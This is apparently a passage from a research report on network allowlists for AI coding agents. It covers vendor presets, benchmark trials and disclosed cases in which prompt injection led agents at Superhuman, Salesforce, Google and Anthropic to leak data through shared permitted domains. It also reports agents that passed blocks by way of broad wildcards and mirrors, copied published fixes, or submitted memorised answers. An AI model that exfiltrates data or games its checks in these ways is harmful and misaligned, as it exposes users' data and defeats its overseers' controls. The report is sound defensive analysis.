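Even so, the network restriction by itself made only one task impossible. The task is to count the tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset, and it needs a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for publishing AI models and data. Agents still passed in 13 trials by submitting the right number without counting the tokens. The benchmark checks only the number, which the models may have memorised.

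Other blocked material was available from permitted hosts. For example, an agent could get R packages from a different repository, or download model files from an old Hugging Face storage folder in Amazon's cloud. The Hugging Face download worked because the allowlist includes *.amazonaws.com, a wildcard that also covers storage rented by other Amazon customers. Several of the researchers' substitute solutions relied on copies stored on GitHub.

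The list therefore ruled out few tasks partly because some of its entries were very broad. A list that allowed only particular storage folders and code repositories would probably have made more tasks impossible. Egress limits ruled out one task in 89 under a generous 205-domain list, and it would be a mistake to apply that result to a narrow one.

### Thousands of refusals

The researchers counted every action that the strictest policy blocked, using the 2,051 trials with complete records.

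| What the policy blocked | Blocked actions | Trials with at least one | Average in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 |
| Actions needing more privileges | 392 | 283 | 1.4 |
| Writes to protected files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network refusals made up 90.5% of all refusals, mostly because agents and their tools kept retrying. The researchers estimate that 62% of the refused network requests were to a destination the proxy had already refused in the same trial. One trial had 171 network refusals. Some retries were automatic, since package installers normally retry failed downloads, but the records don't distinguish these from retries an agent chose to make. Agents didn't repeat attempts that ended in a file or privilege error, perhaps because those errors look final.

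An administrator who judged this policy by its logs could easily blame the wrong restriction. Losing root access reduced agents' success more than the proxy did, but it would leave only a few hundred log entries, compared with 5,250 refusals in the proxy's log. Counting each destination once per trial would reduce the refusals to about 2,000. That would still overstate the need for new allowlist entries, because agents often found what they wanted elsewhere.

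There would still be pressure to widen the list, because the detours take time. Suppose a developer notices that her agent spends half an hour hunting for model files, and asks for access to Hugging Face. The approver can see immediately how much time this would save. The new entry would make one more task possible and shorten several others, but it would also give every agent that uses the list access to another shared destination. The researchers refused to make an exception for the impossible task, but nobody was waiting for its results. An approver in a company, with a developer waiting, would find it harder to refuse.

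On the other hand, the developer may never learn that the allowlist was the problem. The proxy returns its error to the agent, which keeps working, and she sees only a slow run, a larger bill or a wrong answer. This could keep requests for exceptions down for a while. But when she loses patience, she could turn off the whole restriction, because she doesn't know which destination to ask for.

Clearer refusals might reduce the waste without adding entries to the allowlist. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system for training AI agents in which the proxy gives a reason with each refusal, so that tools stop immediately instead of hanging. Its rules can also cover individual web paths and methods, and in some environments they permit downloads of AI models but refuse datasets from Hugging Face. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents find bugs, instructs agents to treat a 403 error as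 final and not to try other mirrors. Davidovich and colleagues gave their agents no such instruction, so those agents may have retried more than agents would at a company that explains its policy.

No one could request an exception during the experiment, and the list never changed, so the researchers measured a performance loss that might lead people to widen a list but did not observe any widening. The results also come from a single benchmark. Three trials per task are too few to rank pairings that differ by a point or two, and the researchers don't rank them. They didn't measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop, so a company can't tell from the study whether the loss is worth accepting.

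### Experiments that changed network access

Very few experiments seem to have changed network access and nothing else. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test on unsolved problems in theoretical science, includes a small one. The model Qwen3.8-Max attempted the same 82 problems with and without web access. According to another model that judged the answers, it solved five in both cases, but web access raised the number of substantial partial results from 59 to 68. Changing the harness while keeping the web off made an equally large difference, so the gain from web access was modest. The experiment compared full access with none and didn't test an allowlist.

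A different problem with coding benchmarks is that the answers are often on the web, since many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited 439 trials of DeepSeek and Qwen models with network access and found that the agents had fetched the published fix in 312. They passed 96% of the scored trials in which they fetched it, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild a program without seeing its code. When three of the stronger models had open internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for cheating. The judges often disagreed, so those rates are rough.

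*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a test of writing software documentation, had the same problem. In 31% of runs of an earlier version, the agent retrieved the original change it was supposed to work out for itself. When scores fall after a researcher blocks the web, it may therefore be only because agents can no longer copy the answer. In ordinary work the bug usually has no published fix, so the same block would reduce performance less than the benchmark suggests.

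A study by Cursor, which makes a coding agent, comes closer to testing an allowlist. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared the usual set-up with one that allowed connections only to package registries and also hid the code's later history. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain attributes the drops largely to lost opportunities to look up answers. An automated audit supports this explanation, showing that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes.

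The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. If it was solving most of the tasks itself, as Jain's explanation implies, then an allowlist limited to package registries did little to hinder that work. But the tasks ran in prebuilt software environments, so the agent probably had less to download than one setting up a new project.

Restrictions hurt performance much more when the task itself is to send something out. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested one small model in a sandbox with no network access. On harmless tasks, it succeeded in 6 of 8 runs in one group and 12 of 24 in another, and it failed every task that required an upload. An allowlist with a single entry for the receiving service could have permitted those uploads.

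A version of Boundary-Bench that restricts only the network should be feasible, because the software already has separate settings for network, files and privileges. The trials ran on a system covered by Harbor's *Network Policy* documentation, which lists the cloud service that hosted them among those that can enforce an allowlist. Running the 36 tasks that need outside hosts, while leaving root access intact, would give a direct estimate of how much the 205-domain list hinders agents.

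## How agent vendors' permitted destinations have changed

Davidovich and colleagues kept their 205-domain list fixed during the experiment, but the companies that make coding agents can change theirs at any time. Several of these companies supply a preset allowlist and publish it in their documentation. Old and new editions of that documentation give researchers a dated record of what the presets permit, which they lack for enterprise policies. The record doesn't show which destinations customers add to the preset or how many customers turn the restriction off.

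Widening the default list of permitted destinations affects every customer who leaves the settings alone, whereas adding an option, such as a switch for unrestricted access, affects only those who choose it. Counting these options as defaults would make almost every vendor seem to be loosening its policy, because products tend to gain settings as they mature.

The table compares settings from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent*, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* and *Cloud environment setup*, and Kiro's *Internet Access*, and from later editions of each. A wildcard counts as one entry.

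| Product and date | Default for the agent | Entries in the preset | Who can widen access | Traffic outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud, May and September 2026 | No internet | 71 | Whoever configures the environment | Setup scripts |
| Copilot agent, 2025 preview | Preset list | Not stated | Whoever sets the repository's variables | Not stated |
| Copilot agent, August 2026 | Preset list | 216 | Repository administrators, unless the organisation stops them | Setup steps and some outside tools |
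| Claude Code cloud, July 2026 | Preset list | 202 | The user | GitHub operations and connectors |
| Claude Code cloud, November 2026 | Preset list | Probably about 200 | The user | The same, plus hosts with a stored key |
| Claude Managed Agents, June 2026 | Everything except a safety blocklist | Not stated | The developer | Web search and page fetching |
| Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | Not stated, but Anthropic recommends a list | 36 | The developer | Attached files and repositories |
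| Kiro, December 2025 and October 2026 | Not stated | 73 | The user | Not stated |

The number of entries in a preset is a poor measure of how much the product permits. OpenAI's 71 entries include whole domains such as google.com and azure.com, while GitHub mostly lists individual hosts.

### Codex started with no internet access

*Container script firewall is overly restrictive* (BadPirate, 2025) is an April 2025 bug report about a script that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a container, an isolated environment on the user's computer. The script blocked all outbound traffic, so BadPirate had to add tools and install packages manually. An OpenAI maintainer replied that the block was "intentional, at least for now", because an agent with network access might install vulnerable packages or leak the user's code.

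BadPirate had already started writing a setting to lift the block. The maintainer thought the setting was reasonable but suggested a name beginning with "dangerously". It would have allowed access to the whole internet, although the stated needs were package downloads, tests and Git operations. A short list of package registries and code hosts might have covered most of those needs.

BadPirate later complained that Codex couldn't test a website because the sandbox, the restricted space in which its commands run, stopped it from opening a port on the local machine. As in Boundary-Bench, the network rules weren't the only obstacle, and allowing more outbound destinations wouldn't have fixed this problem.

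OpenAI added internet access to the cloud version of Codex on 3 June 2025 and left it off by default. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Codex agent internet access* (2025) that users who turned it on could choose a preset of 71 domains called "Common dependencies". He warned that any of these domains might offer a way to exfiltrate data, so he liked OpenAI's advice to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally read from a site rather than change or upload anything.

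The preset still had 71 entries in May 2026, and the September Chinese edition, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, has the same entries in the same order. OpenAI could have swapped some entries during the first year without changing the total, but the list was the same length at three dates over 15 months, which is evidence against steady growth.

OpenAI promises to update the list "based on feedback and as the tooling ecosystem evolves". It seems to have added nothing between May and September, although feedback would probably lead mostly to additions, as complaints to firewall administrators do. Its advice also became slightly more restrictive. In May, it offered the preset as a way to avoid trial and error, whereas in September it suggested starting from the preset and narrowing it.

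The list may have been broad enough from the start that it didn't need to grow. OpenAI doesn't say whether preset entries cover subdomains, but they probably do. GitHub serves public files from raw.githubusercontent.com, so an entry for githubusercontent.com would be of little use if it covered only that exact name. If the same rule applies to google.com, that entry covers far more than package downloads.

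Codex also has less need for exceptions because its internet block applies only once the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that a setup script can install a project's packages with full internet access before then. The agent isn't yet reading bug reports or web pages at that stage, so a stranger's text can't mislead it. A malicious package could still send data out while the script installs it.

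On a user's own machine, Codex also keeps the network off unless the user enables it. By default, its web search uses an OpenAI-maintained index rather than contacting each site, so the agent can read documentation from sites that aren't on an allowlist.

### Complaints about blocked domains

Several Codex users have complained on OpenAI's forum about blocked connections. The clearest request for a wider list is *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, which a user had posted by October 2025. The user had selected unrestricted access but reported reaching only common package registries. They asked OpenAI to open access for trusted developers or create a process for requesting domains. They also claimed that the list hadn't changed "for years", but Codex's cloud version had offered internet access for only about four months.

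Other complaints concern destinations that users had already permitted. In *Codex additional allowed domains doesn't work*, a user had listed Google's font servers, but Codex still couldn't load the fonts and the website wouldn't build. One person replied that the fonts come from two hosts and both names must match exactly. Both were on the user's list, although the post spelled them with spaces. Another suggestion was to store the fonts inside the project, so that they wouldn't need an allowlist entry.

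In *Codex internet access not working*, one user couldn't reach a financial service and another couldn't reach OpenAI's API. Someone replied that Node.js programs had to be configured to use the proxy, but the second user had already tried this without success. By May 2026, another user had reported in *Hosted Shell container cannot clone from github.com* that a permitted connection to GitHub had stopped working in a related OpenAI product.

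Most of these users needed a working connection to a site that was already permitted, rather than more permitted sites. None of the posts shows that a user gave up and allowed everything. The posts also come only from people who had trouble, since anyone who used the 71 domains without difficulty had no reason to write.

Pressure to allow more destinations can also come from companies whose products work alongside the agent. CodeRabbit, which sells a code-review tool, tells customers who use it in Claude Code's cloud environments to keep Anthropic's default domains and add CodeRabbit's own. It recommends listing exact names because a wildcard would allow subdomains the tool doesn't need. Each such product adds a few entries to the allowlist, much as Microsoft 365 does to a company's firewall.

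### GitHub gave organisations control but left repositories in charge

GitHub's Copilot agent, which proposes changes to a repository through pull requests, had its firewall on by default during the 2025 public preview. According to GitHub's documentation for the preview, users could set repository variables to add destinations, replace the default list or turn the firewall off. The documentation mentions no organisation-wide settings.

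By April 2026, GitHub had given organisation owners a settings page where they could require or forbid the firewall and the recommended list, or leave each decision to individual repositories. "Let repositories decide" was the default for both. Repositories could also add their own allowlist entries unless an owner disabled this. Unless an owner changed these defaults, the people running each project could still widen the policy.

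GitHub combines an organisation's custom list with each repository's own, and repositories can't remove the organisation's entries. If one team needs a supplier's download site and the owner adds it to the organisation's list to avoid answering the same request again, every other team's agent can reach the site too. The entry would be better placed in that team's own repository.

In August 2026, GitHub had separate controls for the Copilot agent and for Copilot code review, which examines proposed changes. A company could permit a package registry for the agent without also permitting it for code review, but it then had a second policy to maintain.

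A custom entry in GitHub's allowlist can be a full web address, which allows access only to that path and everything beneath it. A plain domain is easier to enter, but it also allows all its subdomains, so entering a company's main domain has the same effect as a wildcard entry.

When the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning could increase the number of exceptions, because administrators can paste the address straight into the allowlist. On balance it is probably helpful, since it gives people less reason to turn off the whole firewall.

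The firewall applies to commands that Copilot's agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to setup steps or to servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. The preview documentation didn't list these limits, but the firewall may already have had them.

### How narrow a long list can be

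GitHub's recommended allowlist had 216 entries in August 2026, according to *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of GitHub's allowlist reference. Twenty are numbered storage accounts for files that GitHub's automated jobs produce. Another 23 belong to certificate authorities, whose servers a program may contact to check that an encrypted site is genuine. These 43 entries make the list look long, but each is quite specific.

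Six of GitHub's entries are limited to a path. Four of them cover folders in Google's cloud storage: two for the programming language Dart, one for Go and one for test versions of Chrome. Anthropic's list for Claude Code permits the whole storage host, storage.googleapis.com, and uses a wildcard to permit every subdomain of googleapis.com. Both companies want agents to be able to download software, but GitHub's entries don't generally permit access to a stranger's folder on the same host.

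GitHub's list, though careful, has a redundant entry. It permits a path on www.microsoft.com for checking certificates, which is unnecessary because it also permits all of www.microsoft.com. Someone may have added the broader entry later, or two people may have written the entries for different purposes. Without an older copy of the list, we can't tell which happened or whether the list has grown.

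### Two vendors with nearly the same list

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, has a preset called "Common dependencies" that includes all 71 entries in OpenAI's preset of the same name, plus amazonaws.com and aws.amazon.com. Neither the list nor Kiro's three levels of access changed between December 2025 and the edition of 2 October 2026. At the lowest level, the agent can reach only connected code repositories, and at the highest it can reach any site.

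Such a close match can't be a coincidence. Kiro may have copied OpenAI's list, or both companies may have drawn on an earlier one. Either way, the 71 shared entries don't reflect a separate judgement by Kiro about what developers need. A domain that one vendor included by mistake could spread to other vendors' products even if none of their customers requested it.

Two addresses look like leftovers on the lists of OpenAI, Kiro and GitHub and on Anthropic's list for Claude Code. One is jcenter.bintray.com, for Java packages, and the other belongs to RubyForge, an older site for Ruby software. Neither is on Anthropic's shorter list for Managed Agents, although that list supports both languages. This suggests that ordinary installations no longer need them, but an old project might. Vendors have the same reasons as firewall administrators to leave such entries alone.

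### Anthropic's list, entry by entry

Anthropic runs virtual machines as cloud environments for its coding agent, Claude Code. An edition of *Claude Code on the web* from before July 2026 called their default level of network access "Limited". By July, Anthropic called the same kind of default "Trusted", and users could also choose no access, full access or a custom list. In November, Anthropic again called it "Limited", with a ticked box that allows the preset domains.

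These name changes didn't open the default to new kinds of sites. Before the November version, a user could permit every destination by entering a lone asterisk in a custom list. The environment still appeared as "Custom", so an administrator glancing at it might have assumed that it was restricted. Such an environment now appears as "Full".

The domains themselves did change. The comparison below covers only categories that appear in both editions.

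| Interval | Categories compared | Entries before | Entries after | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 to July 2026 | 14 | 180 | 191 | 13 | 2 |
| July 2026 to November 2026 | 10 | 132 | 132 | 8 | 8 |

The additions in the first interval include Apple's and Android's developer sites, a wildcard for the Linux distribution NixOS, and hosts for three monitoring services. Anthropic removed only kotlin.org and its www address, replacing them with the equivalent addresses at kotlinlang.org, apparently to correct the address of the Kotlin programming language's website. It is unknown whether kotlin.org ever posed a danger to Claude Code users like that of the misspelled domains Roth and colleagues found on websites' allowlists.

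The net gain of 11 entries in 180, about 6%, fits the prediction that a preset will grow as developers adopt new tools, but the interval was short and most of the additions were specific hosts. The second interval doesn't show the same growth. Anthropic added four addresses of its own, three hosts for software downloads and a wildcard for Cloudflare's storage service. It seems to have removed one Datadog host and all the entries for Statsig, which companies use to test product features, and Sentry, which collects error reports.

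The count stayed at 132, but the places an intruder might send data changed. The new Cloudflare wildcard covers storage that Cloudflare rents to outside customers and Anthropic doesn't control. Sentry and Statsig receive data from their customers' programs, so removing them may have closed a route for sending data out. The list still has wildcards for Datadog, another monitoring service, and one for Amazon's cloud. Adding Cloudflare and removing Sentry would have made little difference to an intruder who could already use one of those wildcards.

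### Access that doesn't appear on the list

Some of Claude Code's traffic bypasses the allowlist. GitHub operations go through a special proxy, and connectors to outside tools send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. Both still work when a user sets network access to none, and the agent can still contact Anthropic's API.

By November, Anthropic had added another such route. A user can store a key for an outside service and name the hosts that should receive it. Anthropic's proxy attaches the key after the request has left the virtual machine, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. But storing a key also lets the agent reach those hosts even if the environment's access level would block them, and the hosts don't appear among the allowed domains.

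This is still a sensible trade for many users because it hides the key from a misled agent. In July, Anthropic had no secure store for keys and warned users not to put them in an environment's settings, where anyone using the environment could read them. Anthropic also limits organisation members who aren't administrators to one exact host per key. Other users can enter a wildcard.

The GitHub proxy's rules became looser in one respect. In July, the agent could push changes only to the branch it was working on. In November, the proxy blocked the agent from deleting branches but no longer limited which ones it could update. Anthropic tells users to set that limit on GitHub instead, so a company that relied on the old rule would have to notice the change and write a replacement.

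The proxy also allows less than an ordinary allowlist entry for github.com. It serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and refuses to download source archives from any other repository, even a public one. This makes an attacker's repository harder to reach through the proxy than through a firewall that checks only hostnames. But the agent can still fetch individual public files through another GitHub domain on the default allowlist.

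Anthropic does not let an organisation impose one allowlist on every member's environments. An owner can share an environment with a standard list, but members can create their own environments and choose the access level. A cautious owner's list may stay short while members do most of their work in other environments.

### When users edit the list themselves

Claude Science, Anthropic's application for scientific research, runs analysis code on each member's computer. The code can reach package registries and research databases on a built-in list. By default, members can turn off any group of domains except package management, and can add other domains one at a time or by pasting in a list. Until an organisation takes over the list, members approve and add their own exceptions.

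A Claude Science member who needs a new database can permit it faster than the finance team could write a ticket. Because the entry affects only one computer, the member also bears more of the risk than an employee who requests a company-wide rule, but the computer may contain data belonging to colleagues or research subjects.

Anthropic limits these additions with a blocklist, and neither members nor settings can remove anything from it. The list covers common destinations for moving data out of the sandbox, including anonymous file-upload sites, sites for sharing pasted text, and services that accept messages without an account.

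Claude Science also blocks storage.googleapis.com and similar addresses that serve many customers' storage folders from a single host name. If a folder has its own host name, such as example.storage.googleapis.com, a member can permit it individually. Claude Code's preset permits storage.googleapis.com itself. Anthropic therefore treats the same host as a normal source of downloads in Claude Code and a likely exit for stolen data in Claude Science. The difference may reflect what each product's users need, but a vendor can permit cloud storage without permitting every customer's folder, as Claude Science does.

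When Cursor introduced network controls for agents in version 2.5, it invited users to suggest common domains for its built-in allowlist. It also offered a stricter level that permits only the domains on a project's own list, and another that permits everything. One user welcomed the strict level because most of their projects needed only a package registry and a couple of other hosts.

An administrator's list in Cursor replaces the built-in one instead of adding to it, so a company can start with only the domains it has chosen. A user immediately asked whether there was a way to include Cursor's defaults, and a Cursor representative replied that administrators would have to copy them in. Companies that do so will start with all of the defaults, and their copies won't change when Cursor removes an entry.

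### Asking for permission less often

An agent can also ask its user for permission to act outside its sandbox. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Approvals that end with the session can't accumulate like permanent allowlist entries, but the user may have to grant them again in the next session.

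OpenAI says Codex's Auto-review feature is meant to reduce how often people have to stop and approve actions. Codex sends the proposed action and its recent context to another agent, which can approve low-risk requests without interrupting the user. That agent can also approve high-risk requests if it finds that the user has given enough authorisation.

This is evidence that vendors face the same pressure as a firewall team with impatient colleagues, but not that OpenAI's default destinations have widened. OpenAI gives no figures for how many requests Auto-review approves, how often people would have refused them, or how many concern the network. If the reviewing agent is more careful than a tired developer, the feature could even narrow access in practice.

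### Anthropic's retreat from open access

Security incidents involving AI agents drew attention between July and September 2026. Narrower vendor policies afterwards would be evidence against the idea that allowlists only widen. The clearest change toward a narrower policy is in Claude Managed Agents, a service developers use to run their own agents on Anthropic's machines.

In June, Managed Agents gave an agent unrestricted network access by default, apart from a general safety blocklist. Anthropic's sample code used the same setting, so a developer who copied it would get the same access. Anthropic advised using a limited allowlist in production and auditing it regularly, but put this advice below the samples.

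The November edition of Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* uses limited access in its samples and recommends it unless an agent must reach sites that the developer can't list in advance. It also has a new section on the dangers of unrestricted access, where Anthropic warns that "model behavior is not a security control" and that an agent may try another method after a site blocks its request.

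Whether the default itself changed is less clear. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of personal notes on the service, reports that a request that omits the network setting gets unrestricted access. The notes seem to describe an earlier edition, because they also say that the setting doesn't limit web search. In November, Anthropic no longer labelled either mode as the default. Developers who copy the new samples will get a restricted agent, but existing programs that omit the setting may still get an unrestricted one.

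A developer can use one setting to permit 36 package and code hosts so that the agent can install software. None is a wildcard or a general cloud-storage address. Claude Code's list of about 200 domains serves a wider range of projects, including ones that use cloud services, but the difference suggests that much of the longer list isn't needed to install common packages.

Anthropic also extended the network limits in Managed Agents to web search and page fetching. In June, the network setting didn't affect these tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. By November, an agent with limited access could fetch pages only from hosts on the developer's list, and its search results omitted all other hosts. Anthropic says the egress list in Cowork, another of its agents, still doesn't cover web search.

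The new rule may also push developers to permit more hosts. When a developer adds a host so that the agent can read its pages, every program in the sandbox can reach that host too. In June, an agent could have read a public forum through Anthropic's servers while the sandbox had no direct connection to it. In November, the developer has to permit the forum for both page fetches and the sandbox, so code in the sandbox might be able to post there as well as read.

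Anthropic doesn't mention the summer's incidents as a reason for these changes. Managed Agents was still in beta, and companies often tighten a product's settings as it matures. Other vendors' lists changed little over the same period. OpenAI's preset was the same in September as in May, with access still off by default, and Kiro's was the same in October as the previous December. The timing fits a response to the incidents, but Anthropic had begun moving in this direction before they happened, when it advised using a limited list in June.

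## What permitted destinations have let through

Package registries, code hosts and document services are on agents' allowlists because people need them for work, but many of them are shared, so an attacker can also receive data there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) covers entries that companies commonly add. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits when customers worry about those products, but its description of who can use these sites is easy to check.

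| Entry | Why companies add it | Who else can receive data there | Would a more exact host name help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | To install JavaScript packages | Anyone with a free account, who can publish a package | No, all publishers share the host |
| github.com | To fetch code | Anyone with an account, who can create a public repository | No, all repositories share the host |
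| docs.google.com | To read the company's own documents | Anyone who creates a Google Form | No, forms and documents share the host |
| *.amazonaws.com | To reach one storage folder or server | Any customer of Amazon's cloud | Often, because many customers have their own host names |

An allowlist that filters by host name has to permit or refuse each of the first three sites as a whole. A developer's list of ten entries may well include npm and GitHub, which accept uploads and so could receive stolen data. That makes it riskier than a list whose ten entries each have only a 2% chance of accepting stolen data, which would usually be safe.

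Cloud storage gives the administrator more choice. Suppose an agent needs files from a company's storage account on Microsoft's cloud. An entry for examplecorp.blob.core.windows.net permits only that account. An attacker could receive data there only by getting into the account or finding that the company lets strangers write to it. The wildcard *.blob.core.windows.net permits every Microsoft customer's storage, including any account the attacker opens. The agent works equally well with either entry, so the developer who asked for access wouldn't notice which one the administrator chose.

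The extra breadth of a wildcard entry can be useful, as when Boundary-Bench agents got Hugging Face files through *.amazonaws.com. But a misled agent could use the same entry to send files to a stranger's folder.

### Google Forms as a way out

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, permitted docs.google.com in its Content Security Policy. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's host a request that can carry data, so a policy that limits image sources also works as an egress allowlist.

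In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a malicious message in the inbox led the assistant to submit other emails to a Google Form that the researchers controlled. One response leaked the full text of several emails containing financial, legal and medical information, and another leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor doesn't explain why Superhuman had permitted the form's domain, though an email program has obvious reasons to work with Google Docs.

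PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. The following Monday, Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features with an initial patch, and began deploying fixes a day later. PromptArmor also found that the assistant's web search could open any address, so removing docs.google.com from the policy would have left another way to send data out.

Allowing only read requests, as OpenAI recommends for Codex, would not have protected users either, because Google Forms can accept an answer through a read request.

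PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how the same researchers sent emails from OpenAI's Codex to a Google Form. They reported this in April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time they published on 21 May. They don't say whether an allowlist applied to the request, so the case is evidence that Google Forms is a convenient destination for stolen data, but not that an allowlist failed.

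### A domain that Salesforce let lapse

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and sales leads, and its Agentforce agents read and act on those records. In July 2025 Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, found an expired domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, in the Content Security Policy that covered Agentforce. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes it as a trusted Salesforce domain, and the domain's name suggests that Salesforce once used it for a content-management service.

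Noma bought the domain for $5. In its demonstration, an Agentforce agent sent the email addresses of sales leads to a server at that domain. Noma warned that customers' contact details, sales plans and internal messages could have leaked the same way.

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's account in full, including the policy. The policy permitted images from 22 domains, 15 of them wildcards, including `*.amazonaws.com`. By PromptArmor's reasoning, any Amazon customer could have received data through that entry, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain. Noma wrote that taking the data out would have been impossible without a way past the policy, but doesn't report testing the Amazon entry.

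Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days and later regained control of the domain. On 8 September it began blocking addresses in agents' output that weren't on a trusted list, according to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* doesn't mention the flaw, although it records two changes in August 2025 that made agents ask a person to confirm certain actions, as a precaution against prompt injection.

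PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* calls blocking untrusted addresses "a powerful defense", but notes that it covers only what an agent displays and not the other tools it can use.

The change also required each customer to maintain a list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed, or risk broken links and images. Entries can include wildcards and apply across the organisation's whole Salesforce system, so a domain added for one agent is available to everything else in that system.

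For a newer product, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives docs.google.com as an example of an address to add so that the agent can work with Google documents. Superhuman leaked email through the same host. Salesforce administrators can reduce the risk by refusing images from a trusted domain, as PromptArmor recommends, but Salesforce's short instructions don't mention this. The instructions show a vendor encouraging customers to permit a shared destination after tightening its own rules, though they aren't evidence of a new leak.

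### An unsafe entry in Google's default list

Google's code editor Antigravity includes an agent that can open web pages in a browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that Google's default allowlist for that browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever arrives there.

Developers use services like webhook.site to check what their programs send, which probably explains why it was on the allowlist. Allowing it is still much harder to defend than allowing GitHub, because few projects need it every day and a developer who wanted it for a test could have added it temporarily.

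In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent sent private code and the credentials for an Amazon cloud account to an address there. The attack required the browser feature to be on, but the researchers otherwise used Google's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask a person for review. They also found three ways to take data out without the browser, so a better browser allowlist would have solved only part of the problem.

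Google's main response was a warning about the risk of data exfiltration, which Antigravity already showed to new users. PromptArmor published the flaw without reporting it privately because Google had indicated that it knew of such risks. Willison (2025) wrote about the disclosure on 25 November in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

Google based Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, another maker of coding tools. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and later found that Antigravity still had them, according to *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He adds that Google started documenting the problems publicly after researchers began to report them. The webhook.site entry may have come with the Windsurf code, or Google may have added it.

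### Anthropic's own service as a shared destination

Claude can run code in a sandbox, and in 2025 Anthropic gave that sandbox limited network access. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list was api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to reach Anthropic's services. Those services include file storage for any customer with an Anthropic key. Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, explains that a misled Claude could therefore upload a user's file to a stranger's account.

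Some Claude plans had network access on by default. Anthropic provided it so that Claude could use resources such as code repositories and Anthropic's own APIs, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Anthropic's domain had the same weakness as GitHub, because the sandbox checked which host received the data but not which account. A reviewer looking for suspicious outside companies would probably have overlooked the vendor's own domain.

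Rehberger demonstrated the flaw by taking a user's most recent chat. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, enough for a large collection of documents. Claude refused many of his attempts, but he eventually got the attack to work reliably.

When he reported the flaw on 25 October 2025, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that it had made a process error. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to outsiders, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

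Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Claude could then still use Anthropic's services but not reach a stranger's account. Removing the allowlist entry would also have blocked the leak, but it would have stopped any legitimate work that relied on that entry.

The entry was still a problem in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for everyday office tasks. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork could send a user's files to another Anthropic account without asking for approval. The demonstration used a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed the flaw. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, pointed out that Cowork's default allowlist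 was meant to help protect users against this kind of theft.

### Which of these faults are erosion

The Salesforce case is the clearest example of erosion. The entry for my-salesforce-cms.com presumably did little harm while Salesforce owned the domain. When the registration expired, the list became less safe without anyone editing it or requesting an exception. Roth and colleagues had already found the same kind of fault in other websites' policies.

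Even here, Noma doesn't say when the domain expired. If it expired before Salesforce put Agentforce behind the policy, the policy had eroded, but for Agentforce's customers the allowlist had included an expired domain from the first day.

The Google and Anthropic entries appear to have been unsafe from the start. PromptArmor found webhook.site in the list that came with a new product, and Rehberger examined Anthropic's list soon after the company introduced network access. Neither describes administrators gradually widening a narrower list. A periodic review might also have missed both faults unless the reviewer asked who else could receive data at those domains, since both still belonged to their expected owners.

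Cowork is harder to classify. Anthropic carried an existing flaw into a new product, so for Cowork's users it was there at launch. But Cowork could read folders on a person's computer, whereas Rehberger's demonstration had taken a chat. The allowlist entry permitted the same connection as before but now exposed more valuable data, which comparing old and new copies of the list would not reveal.

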